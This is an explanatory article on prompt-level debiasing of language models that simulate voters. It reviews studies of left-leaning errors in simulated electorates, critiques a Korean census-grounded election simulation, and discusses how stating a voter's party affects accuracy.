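# Prompt-level debiasing of LLM political agents

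## Simulated voters and the lean they inherit

Researchers simulate voters by describing each one to a language model and asking it to vote or fill in a survey as that person. They repeat this for hundreds or thousands of voters and compare the totals with a real election or poll. The totals are often too far to one side, usually the left. Prompt-level debiasing tries to correct this lean by rewriting the voter descriptions or the instructions around them, without changing the model.

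Simulated voters attract interest largely because polling has become far more expensive as fewer people answer surveys. Some researchers are now exploring whether AI respondents could make up for the missing responses, according to the University of Michigan Alumni Association's *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (2026).

### From a language model to a simulated voter

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. It picks a likely word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Out of One, Many*. After "Can you come", "home" is probable and "bananas" is not, while after "Can you eat" the reverse is true. Simulated voting relies on the same effect, because placing a description of a person before a question changes the probabilities of the answers.

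A base model is a model that only continues text. Developers usually train it further on examples of instructions and human ratings of its replies until it behaves like an assistant, and it is then called an instruction-tuned model. Such a model typically takes a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question. In this line of work, the system prompt contains a persona, which is a written description of the person the model should play, and rules for answering, such as "name one candidate and nothing else". A model given a persona and a ballot is a simulated voter, which many papers call an agent.

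Argyle and colleagues turned this into a method and named it silicon sampling. They wrote a short first-person backstory ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") for each of thousands of participants in American surveys, using recorded answers on topics such as race, sex, age, income, ideology and party. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, then completed the text. Each participant had one silicon counterpart facing the same task.

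The reason for using real profiles is statistical. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory. The share of people who vote a given way is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

P(B) is how common each kind of person is, and P(V | B) is how that kind of person votes. A model trained on internet text has a skewed P(B), because internet users are not a cross-section of the electorate. Silicon sampling replaces the model's P(B) with the proportions from a nationally representative survey, but it leaves P(V | B) unchanged. If the model is wrong about how 60-year-old churchgoing farmers vote, the simulation will repeat the error even when it includes the right proportion of them. Debiasing prompts are meant to correct P(V | B).

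Argyle and colleagues thought GPT-3 did well in this respect. In one test, people and GPT-3's simulated respondents each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people then judged the lists without knowing their origin. They judged 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's to be human-written. Argyle and colleagues' larger claim was that a model has many biases, so the right backstory can elicit the bias of the right group. Later results are less consistent. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that found good fidelity for some outcomes but distorted groups in other cases.

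### Two things that go by the name of political bias

"Political bias" in a language model can mean the opinions it gives when asked for its own views, or the error it makes when asked to speak for another person. People often confuse the two, but a model can have either without the other.

A model that takes no side as an assistant can still lean when it simulates voters. Suppose a user asks a chat assistant whether the state should require a permit to buy a gun, and it presents both sides evenly and declines to choose. The same model is then given personas for 100 conservatives and 100 liberals. In real life, 20 of those conservatives and 80 of those liberals support the permit, which is 50 percent overall. The model gets the liberals right but simulates 40 conservatives as supporters, perhaps because its training text contained fewer conservatives explaining their views, or because tuning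 taught it to soften positions like theirs. Simulated support is therefore 120 out of 200, or 60 percent, which is ten points too high.

Conversely, an assistant that openly backs one candidate might still mimic the other candidate's voters accurately. If the simulated liberals had fallen to 60 and the conservatives had risen to 40, the overall figure would have been exactly right even though the figures for both groups were wrong.

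Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* that "bias" in statistics is a gap between an estimate and the truth, whereas the usual complaint about a model's politics concerns its distance from neutrality, which nobody has defined well. Simulated voters don't have this problem, because their votes can be compared with those of the real electorate. Below, "directional lean" means an error in that comparison that falls mostly on one political side.

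### Measuring a miss

The signed error for a candidate is the simulated share minus the real share, with the plus or minus kept. The mean absolute error, or MAE, drops the signs and averages the sizes across candidates. Take an invented race with three candidates and two simulations of it, in percent:

| Candidate | Real share | Simulation A | Signed error, A | Simulation B | Signed error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
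| Progressive | 48 | 56 | +8 | 40 | −8 |
| Conservative | 42 | 36 | −6 | 48 | +6 |
| Third candidate | 10 | 8 | −2 | 12 | +2 |

For simulation A the MAE is (8 + 6 + 2) / 3, or about 5.3 points, and for simulation B it is also about 5.3 points. Yet the progressive wins by 20 points in A, while the conservative wins by 8 in B. A researcher who reported only MAE would miss this difference. Averaging the signed errors doesn't help, because the simulated and actual shares each add up to 100, so the signed errors always add up to zero. The signed error has to be reported for a named candidate.

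Adding more simulated voters reduces random error, which is the kind significance tests account for, but it does not reduce a lean. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

### Where the evidence for a lean began

The best-known results are for models that have long since been replaced. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 18 instruction-tuned models to vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, 100 times each. They worded the prompt to get past refusals and switched the order of the names in half the runs. Sixteen of the 18 models chose Biden every time. The exceptions were Google's Gemini Pro 1.0, with 74 Biden votes, and Stanford's Alpaca, with 84.

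*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a case in which a model gave the same answer in all 200 calls, although it correctly put the distribution at 70 to 30 when asked to describe the whole of it in one reply. Repeated calls to an instruction-tuned model can therefore turn a mild preference into a unanimous one, so the 2024 result of "100 out of 100" is probably not a sign of fanaticism. It is good evidence of which way the models lean, but not of how strongly. It also involved no voter profiles, so it is a finding about the models' own choices and only indirectly about simulated voters.

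Potter and colleagues also ran three base models. Llama-3-70B cast 85 votes for Biden and Mixtral cast 47, while the tuned version of each cast 100. Qwen1.5-72B gave Biden all 100 votes both before and after tuning. All 15 of the base Llama model's Trump votes came when Trump's name was listed first, so they may reflect name order. The comparison is more convincing on open questions about the candidates' policies. The tone of the base models' answers favoured Biden less than that of the tuned models' answers, whether the question asked for neutral, positive or negative points.

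Aldahoul and colleagues found the same pattern using a better measure. They asked base and tuned versions of three model families 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, and placed the answers on the scale that separates strong Democrats from strong Republicans. The base versions were mostly near the centre. All three tuned versions were further left, close to the average strong Democrat. This matters for the early optimism about silicon sampling because the original GPT-3 was a base model, and most people who simulate voters now use tuned ones.

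The same study comes closer to simulated voting than the Biden test does, because its prompt told each model to pretend to be a U.S. voter. Every model came out on the Democratic side. The most conservative were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat, while the median real voter was well to the right of the typical model on most issues. Removing the instruction to pretend changed the answers no more than rewording it did. In both cases, agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A role as minimal as "a U.S. voter" therefore leaves much of the model's default answers in place, which is the most direct evidence that simulated voters inherit their lean from the underlying assistant. This evidence does not settle what happens when the persona is detailed. The same models also looked fairly moderate when they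 answered as members of Congress, so the lean depends on the role and on the comparison group.

### The lean in 2026

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent measurement of the assistant's own answers. In the study, 7,434 people rated how much they approved of AI answers on 20 contested American issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT 5.4's default answers scored 0.60 with people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.72 with people on the liberal side, a signed gap of −0.12. The gap was −0.10 for Llama, −0.07 for Gemini, −0.06 for Claude and −0.01 for Grok.

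Stray and colleagues then told GPT to write one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs. Its gap fell to −0.01, with approval of 0.68 and 0.69. This is an impressive result for a change of prompt, but it is of little use for simulated voters, who have to choose a candidate and can't give the balanced reply that suits an assistant. A signed gap near zero also means only that the two sides are equally satisfied. Grok's default answers were just as even-handed by this measure, but both sides approved of them less, at 0.60 and 0.61.

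Courtney Kennedy, vice president of methods at the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, said in the Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, understate disagreement, and capture Republican viewpoints less well than Democratic ones. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and five Pew colleagues (2026) tested "digital twins", simulated respondents that each copy the profile of a real person. The twins estimated the public mood poorly, and their errors were especially bad for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Deane (2026) states in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that the Center does not use AI to create or model public opinion.

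A leftward lean would produce larger errors for Republicans, but such errors don't prove a lean, because they can go in either direction. Pew's result for Black adults, who vote heavily Democratic, also doesn't fit a simple account in which models understand the left and misunderstand the right. Some of the error looks more like caricature. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, found that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

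Verasight, a survey firm that has an interest in the outcome because it sells access to human respondents, says the model it tested pulled every group toward an even split, which is close to the opposite of exaggeration. Its simulated Democrats were off by 13.8 points and its simulated Republicans by 11.7, against 6.6 for the sample as a whole. But in an earlier test by Verasight and the analyst G. Elliott Morris, as quoted by FlowingData, even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump.

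These findings may be less contradictory than they look. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that the models understate group differences on some topics and exaggerate them on others. A more serious problem is that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. On that evidence, a demographic persona can make a model's answers less informative, at least when the aim is to tell groups apart.

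In November, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reported that synthetic polls also forecast elections less accurately than polling averages. They missed the two-party margin in 14 races by 8.3 points, against 6.4 for averages from the same day. These figures are root-mean-square errors, which resemble mean absolute errors but give large misses extra weight. They don't include the direction of the misses, so they cannot show whether the misses favoured one party.

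There is therefore strong evidence that tuned models lean left by default and when told only to be "a voter". The evidence is decent but uneven when they simulate voters with full profiles, and any lean there is mixed with errors that have no political direction.

### Why researchers try the prompt first

Developers can also change a model's politics by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding some answers over others. Potter and colleagues had some success with representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs. This requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which developers keep private for many of the leading models. Outside researchers can only send these models text and get text back, so the prompt is the part they control.

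Changing a prompt is also easier than retraining a model. Rewriting a sentence takes a minute and testing it takes one more run of the simulation, while retraining needs data, computing power and someone who knows how to do it. Prompt changes are also easy to undo, because deleting the added sentence restores the original model. Researchers can even remove one sentence at a time to find out which ones mattered, which is useful for studies like the Korean election study, whose prompt had four parts. Aldahoul and colleagues note that fine-tuning can bring in new biases that depend on the preferences of the people supervising it.

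Some evidence suggests that a few words in a prompt can matter. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a simulation of the European Social Survey in which the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03, so the simulation essentially failed to distinguish high-scoring countries from low-scoring ones. Adding the country's name to the prompt raised the median correlation to 0.52, though the gain varied considerably between survey questions.

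## The four-part prompt tested on Korean elections

*Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (Kang, 2026) combined four wording changes in one prompt and tested it on past South Korean elections. This appears to be the only published test of all four together. Kang, an engineer at Korea University, built a simulation named Dynamo-K. In early runs, nearly all moderate agents voted for the progressive candidate. Moderates made up almost half of the simulated electorate, so no conservative could have won.

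South Korea's main progressive party is the Democratic Party. The main conservative party, now called the People Power Party, has changed its name several times since 2012. This is one reason Kang did not want to rely on what a model learned about the party in training.

### How Dynamo-K builds a voter

Kang starts from a 2 percent sample of the 2020 census, which covers 794,342 people of voting age, and draws 5,000 profiles from it in proportion to each province's population. Each profile has an age, sex, province, education and marital status. Kang then uses probability tables to add an occupation, income level, housing type, religion, main news source and strength of regional identity that fit those facts.

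Political orientation comes from the Korean General Social Survey, an academic survey that began in 2003. For an agent of age a, sex s, region r and education e, the probability of orientation o is

P(o | a, s, r, e) = N(o, a, s, r, e) / Σ N(o′, a, s, r, e), where the sum is over the three orientations o′.

N is the number of survey respondents who match an agent's age, sex, region and education. If 40 respondents match and 18 of them call themselves progressive, the agent has a 45 percent chance of being progressive. If fewer than five match, Kang uses the figures for the whole region or, failing that, the country. Each agent also gets five belief scores between 0 and 1, drawn at random around an average for its orientation. On government responsibility, for example, the averages are 0.75 for progressives, 0.50 for moderates and 0.30 for conservatives.

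This procedure yields about 34 percent conservatives, 33 percent moderates and 33 percent progressives. Kang then relabels agents until the split is 26, 48 and 26 percent, to match Gallup Korea's long-run polling figures. In an electorate of 5,000, about 750 conservatives and progressives become moderates, making up nearly a third of the final moderates. Kang moves the relabelled agents' belief scores 30 percent of the way towards the moderate average and adds a little random noise.

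Some of these agents keep traces of their former politics. A conservative who scored 0.20 on government responsibility ends up at about 0.29. Kang turns scores below 0.3 into phrases such as "prefers small government", so the prompt describes an independent with a conservative view of the state. Real independents also hold such mixed views, so this isn't necessarily a flaw.

The 48 percent figure is more doubtful because it pools Gallup's moderates with people who answered "don't know". Kang says the social survey finds fewer moderates because its ideology question has no "don't know" option, but both the *2003 Korean General Social Survey (KGSS) Questionnaire* (2003) and the *2016 Korean General Social Survey* (2016) from Sungkyunkwan University's Survey Research Center have a code for that answer. Part of the difference may instead come from Kang's filtering, which keeps only respondents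 who gave an orientation.

Pooling centrists with people who don't know their political leaning can enlarge the moderate group considerably. Asia Economy's *Centrist > Progressive > Conservative... 'Winning in the Center is Key to Presidential Victory'* describes a telephone poll before the 2022 presidential election in which 37.0 percent called themselves centrists and 8.5 percent did not know, for a total of 45.5 percent. People who can't place themselves on a scale may have little interest in politics, yet Kang's prompt describes everyone in the combined group as a voter who weighs up both sides.

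Kang also keeps the 26/48/26 split for every election from 2017 to 2025. Jung (2022) reports in *More Koreans now see themselves as conservative than progressive* that a survey of 8,077 adults in autumn 2021 found 30.4 percent conservatives and 22.8 percent progressives, the first conservative lead in five years. An even split misses that shift, which came just before a presidential election that the conservative won by 0.73 points.

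### What the model reads

The system prompt for a moderate begins with an instruction to the model to think and answer like a real Korean with a given profile. Kang's example is a married 38-year-old man with a university degree who lives in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul. He supports no party and has voted for both progressive and conservative candidates. He judges candidates more by their personal qualities, economic record and any scandals than by ideology.

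The rules after the profile require the model to stay faithful to the voter's orientation and, if the voter is a moderate, to compare the two sides evenly. The model must also judge as a real Korean voter with this profile would, not from an AI's point of view.

A second message, the user prompt, gives the candidates, their parties and some political context for the agent's province. The model replies with a reason of two or three sentences, a candidate's name and a confidence score. Kang then counts the votes. A run of 5,000 agents costs about 25 cents.

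Kang credits four techniques with reducing the lean:

- party-alignment cues, such as a sentence saying that a conservative voter tends to like the People Power Party and its predecessors;
- the balanced moderate description, with its voter who has no party and has supported both camps;
- the persona-perspective instruction, which asks for the voter's judgement and not the AI's;
- a reminder in the user prompt that conservatives naturally prefer conservative candidates, that progressives prefer progressive ones, and that moderates should compare both fairly.

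### The comparison with a bare prompt

To measure the effect, Kang reran the simulations of five elections with a bare prompt. It told the model to pretend to be a Korean voter, gave the voter's demographics and asked it to choose a candidate. Kang ran both prompts on two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B from the Chinese company Alibaba and EXAONE-4.0-32B from South Korea's LG AI Research. Both models date from 2025 and are small enough to run on one or two graphics processors, so the results may not carry over to the far more capable models of late 2026.

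In the table, "full" means the complete Dynamo-K prompt. The rate is the moderate-to-progressive rate, which is the share of agents recorded as moderate who voted for the progressive candidate. In the 2020 and 2024 elections, which were parliamentary, the agents chose between parties rather than named politicians.

| Election | Real winner | Model | MAE, bare | MAE, full | Rate, bare | Rate, full | Winner correct, bare | Winner correct, full |
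|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Progressive | Qwen3 | 31.6 | 13.3 | 99% | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| 2017 | Progressive | EXAONE | 18.8 | 12.5 | 75% | 91% | Yes | Yes |
| 2020 | Progressive | Qwen3 | 46.5 | 5.3 | 100% | 56% | Yes | No |
| 2020 | Progressive | EXAONE | 44.8 | 4.1 | 99% | 67% | Yes | Yes |
| 2022 | Conservative | Qwen3 | 48.2 | 2.1 | 98% | 45% | No | Yes |
| 2022 | Conservative | EXAONE | 26.1 | 6.4 | 86% | 28% | No | Yes |
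| 2024 | Progressive | Qwen3 | 49.1 | 4.4 | 2% | 44% | No | No |
| 2024 | Progressive | EXAONE | 46.4 | 3.3 | 100% | 63% | Yes | Yes |
| 2025 | Progressive | Qwen3 | 15.5 | 7.1 | 70% | 74% | Yes | Yes |
| 2025 | Progressive | EXAONE | 41.3 | 12.5 | 96% | 32% | Yes | No |
| Average | | | 36.8 | 7.1 | 82% | 59% | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The MAE fell in every row, on average from 36.8 points to 7.1. The average moderate-to-progressive rate fell from 82 to 59 percent. The number of correct winners stayed at seven out of ten. Kang says the bare prompt was right for the wrong reason, since it produced progressive landslides and progressives won four of the five elections. Guessing "progressive" every time would have scored eight out of ten.

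The full prompt produced three wrong predictions, all of them conservative wins in races that progressives won. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the prompt sometimes overcorrected for a progressive lean.

The two MAE columns are not strictly comparable. For Qwen3 in 2022, the full prompt's MAE of 2.1 is an average over three candidates. The bare prompt's MAE is 48.2, but the average error over those three would have been only 34.4 points even if every simulated voter had chosen the progressive, Lee Jae-myung. The 48.2 makes sense only if Kang averaged over the two main candidates. The bare prompt's 2017 figure has the same problem, since the table gives 31.6 and the highest plausible average over all five candidates was 23.5. Replacing both figures with these maximums lowers the bare prompt's average MAE only to 34.6, so the full prompt's improvement is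 still very large.

### What the averages hide

Under the full prompt, the rates in the ten runs range from 28 to 95 percent, and hardly any are close to the average of 59 percent. Each run had about 2,400 moderates, so sampling error is about two points either way and can't explain the spread. The description of a moderate was the same in every election, but the list of candidates and the political context changed, and these evidently matter as much as the debiasing text.

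The prompt barely helped in the 2017 election. Both models still assigned more than 90 percent of moderates to the progressive candidate, Moon Jae-in, and EXAONE's rate rose from 75 to 91 percent. Simulated voters also rarely chose that election's strong centrist candidate, a separate failure that this kind of wording did not address.

EXAONE's rate moved in the opposite direction in later elections, falling from 86 to 28 percent in 2022 and from 96 to 32 percent in 2025. In the 2025 run, it gave the conservative, Kim Moon-soo, 58.4 percent of the vote, but he actually received 41.2 percent. The full prompt overcorrected in that race, replacing the bare prompt's heavy lean towards the progressives with a lean towards the conservatives.

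The oddest result is from Qwen3 in the 2024 election, where only 2 percent of its moderates voted progressive under the bare prompt, after 98 to 100 percent in the three earlier elections. Kang offers no explanation. The full prompt raised the rate to 44 percent, so in this case it corrected a conservative lean. The 2 percent partly offsets the rates near 100 in the bare prompt's simple average, which would be 91 percent without that run.

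Averaging each rate's distance from 50 percent avoids the cancellation, because rates of 2 and 98 both count as 48 points away. The average distance was 42 points with the bare prompt and 20 with the full prompt. The full prompt moved the rate closer to 50 percent in eight of the ten runs and further away in two, EXAONE in 2017 and Qwen3 in 2025. If an even split is the right target, which is open to dispute, the full prompt reduced the imbalance by about half.

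Rates as extreme as 2 and 100 percent are also poor measures of how strong the underlying lean was, since repeated forced choices exaggerate slight preferences. American simulations that avoid this problem show a smaller lean in the same direction. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes runs that used the model's probability for each candidate rather than a single choice. Every run overestimated Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 presidential vote, by two to six points on average. In a run with demographics only, every state the simulation got wrong was one Donald Trump had won.

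### A starting point that keeps changing

Kang often describes the improvement as a fall from 97 percent, a figure that doesn't appear in the comparison. In the abstract and conclusion, Kang attributes the 97 percent to a "vanilla" prompt and the 82 percent to demographics alone. In the experiment section, however, the vanilla prompt is the one that gives demographics and asks for a vote, and its rate is 82 percent. Kang attributes the 97 percent there to an "initial configuration" but doesn't print its wording.

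Kang also gives two figures for how moderates split after the changes, "approximately 50/50" in the description of the method and 59 percent in the results. Only three of the ten runs, all with Qwen3, came within ten points of an even split. The fall from 82 to 59 percent is the comparison to use, because Kang reports both numbers for the same elections and models.

### What the bare prompt leaves out

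Even that comparison has a serious problem because the bare prompt, as Kang describes it, never gives the agent's political orientation. Dynamo-K's records may list a voter as moderate, but the prompt describes him only as a 38-year-old man with a degree and a home province. The 82 percent is therefore the rate at which the models chose the progressive for a person whose politics they were not given, not the rate at which they misjudged moderates.

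Kang's own numbers support this reading. If the label had influenced the vote, moderates would have voted differently from the electorate as a whole. Kang doesn't give the overall shares under the bare prompt, but for 2025 it is possible to work them out from the MAE, because the simulated ballot had only two names. Lee really received 49.4 percent and Kim 41.2. If L is Lee's simulated share, Kim's is 100 − L, and when Lee wins easily

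MAE = [(L − 49.4) + (41.2 − (100 − L))] / 2 = L − 54.1.

Qwen3's MAE of 15.5 corresponds to Lee winning 69.6 percent of all votes, compared with 70 percent among moderates. EXAONE's MAE of 41.3 corresponds to 95.4 percent, compared with 96 percent among moderates. In both runs, moderates voted like everyone else, as one would expect if the model had no information about who they were.

The full prompt produced a very different electorate. Suppose every agent labelled progressive votes for the progressive candidate and every agent labelled conservative votes for the conservative. If m is the moderate-to-progressive rate in percent, the progressive candidate's share is

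26 + 0.48 × m.

For Qwen3 in 2022, m was 45, so the formula gives 47.6 percent, which matches Lee's simulated share. The formula also comes within 0.3 points of the simulated share for Qwen3 in 2017, 2024 and 2025 and for EXAONE in 2025. It fails only for Qwen3 in 2020, where it gives 52.9 percent and the simulated share was 45.5 percent. In most of these runs, the labelled partisans seem to have almost always voted by their labels, so the result depended only on the moderates.

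This limits how wrong the full prompt can be. With 26 percent of the votes fixed on each side, the progressive share must fall between 26 and 74 percent, however the moderates vote. The bare prompt had no such limit, and some of its runs came close to 100 percent.

By a rough estimate, telling partisan agents which side they were on produced about half of Qwen3's improvement in 2022. Under the bare prompt, 98 percent of its moderates voted for Lee. If they had still done so while the partisans voted by their labels, Lee would have received 73 percent and the average error for the two main candidates would have been about 23 points, compared with 48.2 under the bare prompt and 2.1 under the full prompt. In 2025 the labels probably account for all of Qwen3's improvement, because the MAE halved even though the moderates moved slightly further towards the progressive, from 70 to 74 percent.

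A voter's orientation is basic information that the first silicon samples already included, so stating it is hardly a debiasing technique. A fairer baseline would give each agent its orientation without any of the four parts, but Kang did not run one.

The full prompt also adds more than orientation. It contains belief labels, asks for a reason along with the vote and supplies political context, none of which appear in Kang's short description of the bare prompt. The large fall in MAE is good evidence that the full prompt works better than demographics alone on these two models, but it can't show how much any one sentence contributed.

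### Why the parts need separate tests

Other work gives reason to doubt that every part of such a prompt helps. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) simulated real respondents from American election surveys and changed the prompt one element at a time. Their standard profile already included ideology, so the prompt indicated roughly where each voter stood.

Removing gender from the profile cut the largest error for any gender group by 42 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 22 percent with Llama-3.1-8B. Removing race, however, raised the average error across racial groups by more than 40 percent. The removals did not lower the share of individual votes that the models predicted correctly. Adding an instruction to be fair did not reduce the errors, and it doubled them for one group.

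A sentence meant to help can therefore do harm, and a bundle can hide this if its other parts help enough. In Kang's study, one of the four parts might have pushed EXAONE too far towards the conservatives while the others helped. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation that also covers South Korean elections and lets researchers switch individual mechanisms on and off while everything else stays the same. Unlike Kang's study, it replaces party names with anonymous labels.

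The party-alignment cues cannot directly explain the change among moderates in Kang's study. The cues are in the descriptions of conservative and progressive voters, while the moderate's description names no party, and each agent's prompt contains only its own description. Any benefit from the cues must have come through the partisan agents, and Kang does not report how those agents voted as a group.

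## Naming the parties a voter favours

A party-alignment cue is a sentence in the persona that names the party a voter favours, such as "You are a strong Democrat". Without this cue, the model has to infer the party from facts such as age, region and religion before it can choose a candidate.

The probability of a vote V, given a backstory B, can be broken down to show which errors this corrects:

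P(V | B) = Σ P(V | party, B) × P(party | B), summed over all parties and "no party".

P(party | B) is the model's estimate of which party someone with backstory B supports, and P(V | party, B) is its estimate of how a supporter of that party with that backstory votes. If the model assigns a 70 percent probability that a 60-year-old rural teacher is a progressive, when only half of them are, its simulated teachers will lean too far left. Stating each teacher's actual party in the persona removes this error. It doesn't correct errors in P(V | party, B), such as a wrong estimate of how often supporters don't vote for their party.

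The accuracy of a party cue depends on the information used to choose it. American election surveys record which party people identify with, but Kang's agents have only an estimated ideology. Conservative agents are given a cue towards the People Power Party, which means the researcher, instead of the model, guesses which party they favour. The guess is reasonable, but some conservatives prefer another party. In the 2017 presidential election, the main conservative candidate received 24.0 percent of the vote and Yoo Seung-min, from a breakaway conservative party, received 6.8 percent.

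Cues do not directly help with voters described as having no party. If these voters make up half of the electorate and every group leans ten points to the left, cues that remove the partisans' lean entirely still leave an overall lean of five points.

### Parties that change their names

Stated links should matter most where a model knows little about the parties or its knowledge is out of date. South Korea's main conservative party was the Grand National Party from 1997, the Saenuri Party from 2012 and the Liberty Korea Party from 2017, according to The Asia Business Daily. The same newspaper's *People Power Party to Unveil New Name and Logo in March* recounts that it was then the United Future Party from February to September 2020. It has been the People Power Party since. The party fought the April 2020 election as the United Future Party, but a model has probably seen far less text about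 that name than about the longer-lived ones.

The party nearly changed its name again in 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *People Power Party To Revisit Name Change After Local Elections* reported that it had narrowed the choice to two names when it postponed the decision until after the June local elections. In December, The Korea Herald's *Ex-PPP leader files suit seeking to nullify expulsion from party* (2026) still used the old name. The Asia Business Daily also says South Korea's election commission has confirmed that parties may reuse abandoned names. If a party did so, a model would have to distinguish between two periods under the same name.

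Kang's cue for conservatives names only the People Power Party, which was not on the ballot under that name in 2017 or 2020. If those simulations used the same sentence, the model still had to link the party to its predecessors, the Liberty Korea Party and the United Future Party. Using the name on the ballot would avoid the problem. Cues for renamed parties plausibly help, but their benefit has not been measured.

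### How much depends on party

In *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models*, Qi, Lyu and Luo (2024) offer early evidence that much of a persona's predictive power comes from party information. They simulated American and German survey respondents with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The American personas included race, gender, age, education, income, religion, ideology and party. They counted how often the simulated vote matched the real person's vote.

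The match rate was 95.8 percent for Democrats and 89.9 percent for Republicans. In Germany, it was above 80 percent for the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the far-right AfD, but much lower for the Free Democrats, the Greens and the Left.

If every simulated American partisan voted for their own party, the match rate would equal the share of real partisans who did the same. The American scores may therefore reflect little more than voters' party loyalty and the model's ability to match candidates to parties.

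Qi, Lyu and Luo explain the weaker German results in a similar way. Americans tend to stick with their party, whereas Germans often vote with coalitions in mind. A German party generally needs 5 percent of the national vote to enter parliament, so a Christian Democrat may vote for the Free Democrats to keep a likely coalition partner there. A correct party label then leads the model to predict the wrong vote. This explanation is sensible, but Qi, Lyu and Luo did not test it by adding tactical motives to the personas.

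Von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024) give two other possible explanations in *Vox Populi, Vox AI*. A correct guess is less likely when more parties compete, and less than 5 percent of online content is in German, compared with more than half in English. They too used GPT-3.5, with personas copied from respondents to a survey on the 2017 German election. The model captured the tendencies of partisans but did badly with less typical voters, and overall it favoured the Greens and the Left. Including party affiliation in the personas was not enough to remove this lean.

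*Learning from Convenience Samples* (Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025), a newer study of the same election, measured the effect of leaving out party identification. Party identification was by far the strongest predictor of the vote in the study's data. Dropping it made every method less accurate, including conventional statistical classifiers, but accuracy fell most for language models working from a prompt alone. These models, which included GPT-4o, then overestimated both the AfD and the Left, the parties furthest to the right and the left. So the error that party information had limited was partly a bias towards both extremes, not just a lean to one side.

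Studies of other populations also suggest that party matters. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) found that, for members of the European Parliament, adding only the national party to the name worked nearly as well as adding every attribute. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examined what models given detailed profiles of Americans could predict about a person beyond the average answer to each question, and found most of that signal in the questions about party and ideology. A long profile may therefore be an indirect way of giving the model information that one sentence could state.

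### Associations that come with a party name

A party name also affects how a model interprets the text around it. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) showed this in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* by repeating an experiment that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had run on human coders. The experiment used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, with all party references removed. Each statement appeared in five versions, one with no party cue and one each attributed to the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party and the far-right Freedom Party. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" became "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy".

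The policy itself was the same in every version. Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, labelled each version as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. The Green cue raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points. The Freedom Party cue lowered it by 15.9 points and raised the probability of a "negative" label by 17.2 points.

The ten human coders in the original experiment reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party. The language models also reacted to the centrist parties; the Social Democrats' name added 6.7 points to "positive" labels. The language models reacted more strongly, too. Under the same statistical model, the Green cue raised "positive" labels by about 46 points for the language models and 22 for the humans. The 13.9 figure comes from a more conservative statistical model, so it is not comparable with the 22 points for humans.

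These four models are old, and labelling a statement is a different task from voting. The closest newer test, *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), varied politicians' names instead of party names. It covered 42 combinations of model and language and found that swapping the name in a political sentence could change the sentiment a model assigned to it. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) reports one-sided associations with political figures and parties in six leading models, more often with neutral questions than with provocative ones.

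For a simulated voter, some of this is useful. Real Green voters do tend to be more favourable to immigration, and a model that knew nothing about the party could not reproduce that. The trouble starts when the association is stronger than the real difference. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, describe such exaggeration with a formula:

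predicted average for Republicans = (1 + γ) × real Republican average − γ × real Democratic average.

If γ is zero, the prediction is accurate, and if it is positive, the model exaggerates the difference between the parties. On a seven-point scale where real Republicans average 5 and real Democrats 3, a model with γ at 0.5 places Republicans at 7.5 − 1.5 = 6 and Democrats at 4.5 − 2.5 = 2. If the parties are equally large, the two errors cancel and the overall average stays at 4, so a check for directional lean would not detect them.

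Jeoung and colleagues asked models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Pro where each party stood on issues such as health insurance, then compared the answers with partisans' descriptions of their own views. The models exaggerated the parties' positions more than people who answered the same question did, though some gap was likely because a party's position can differ from its supporters' average. Warning the model about stereotypes, asking it to revise its answer or asking it for reasons could reduce the exaggeration, but did not eliminate it.

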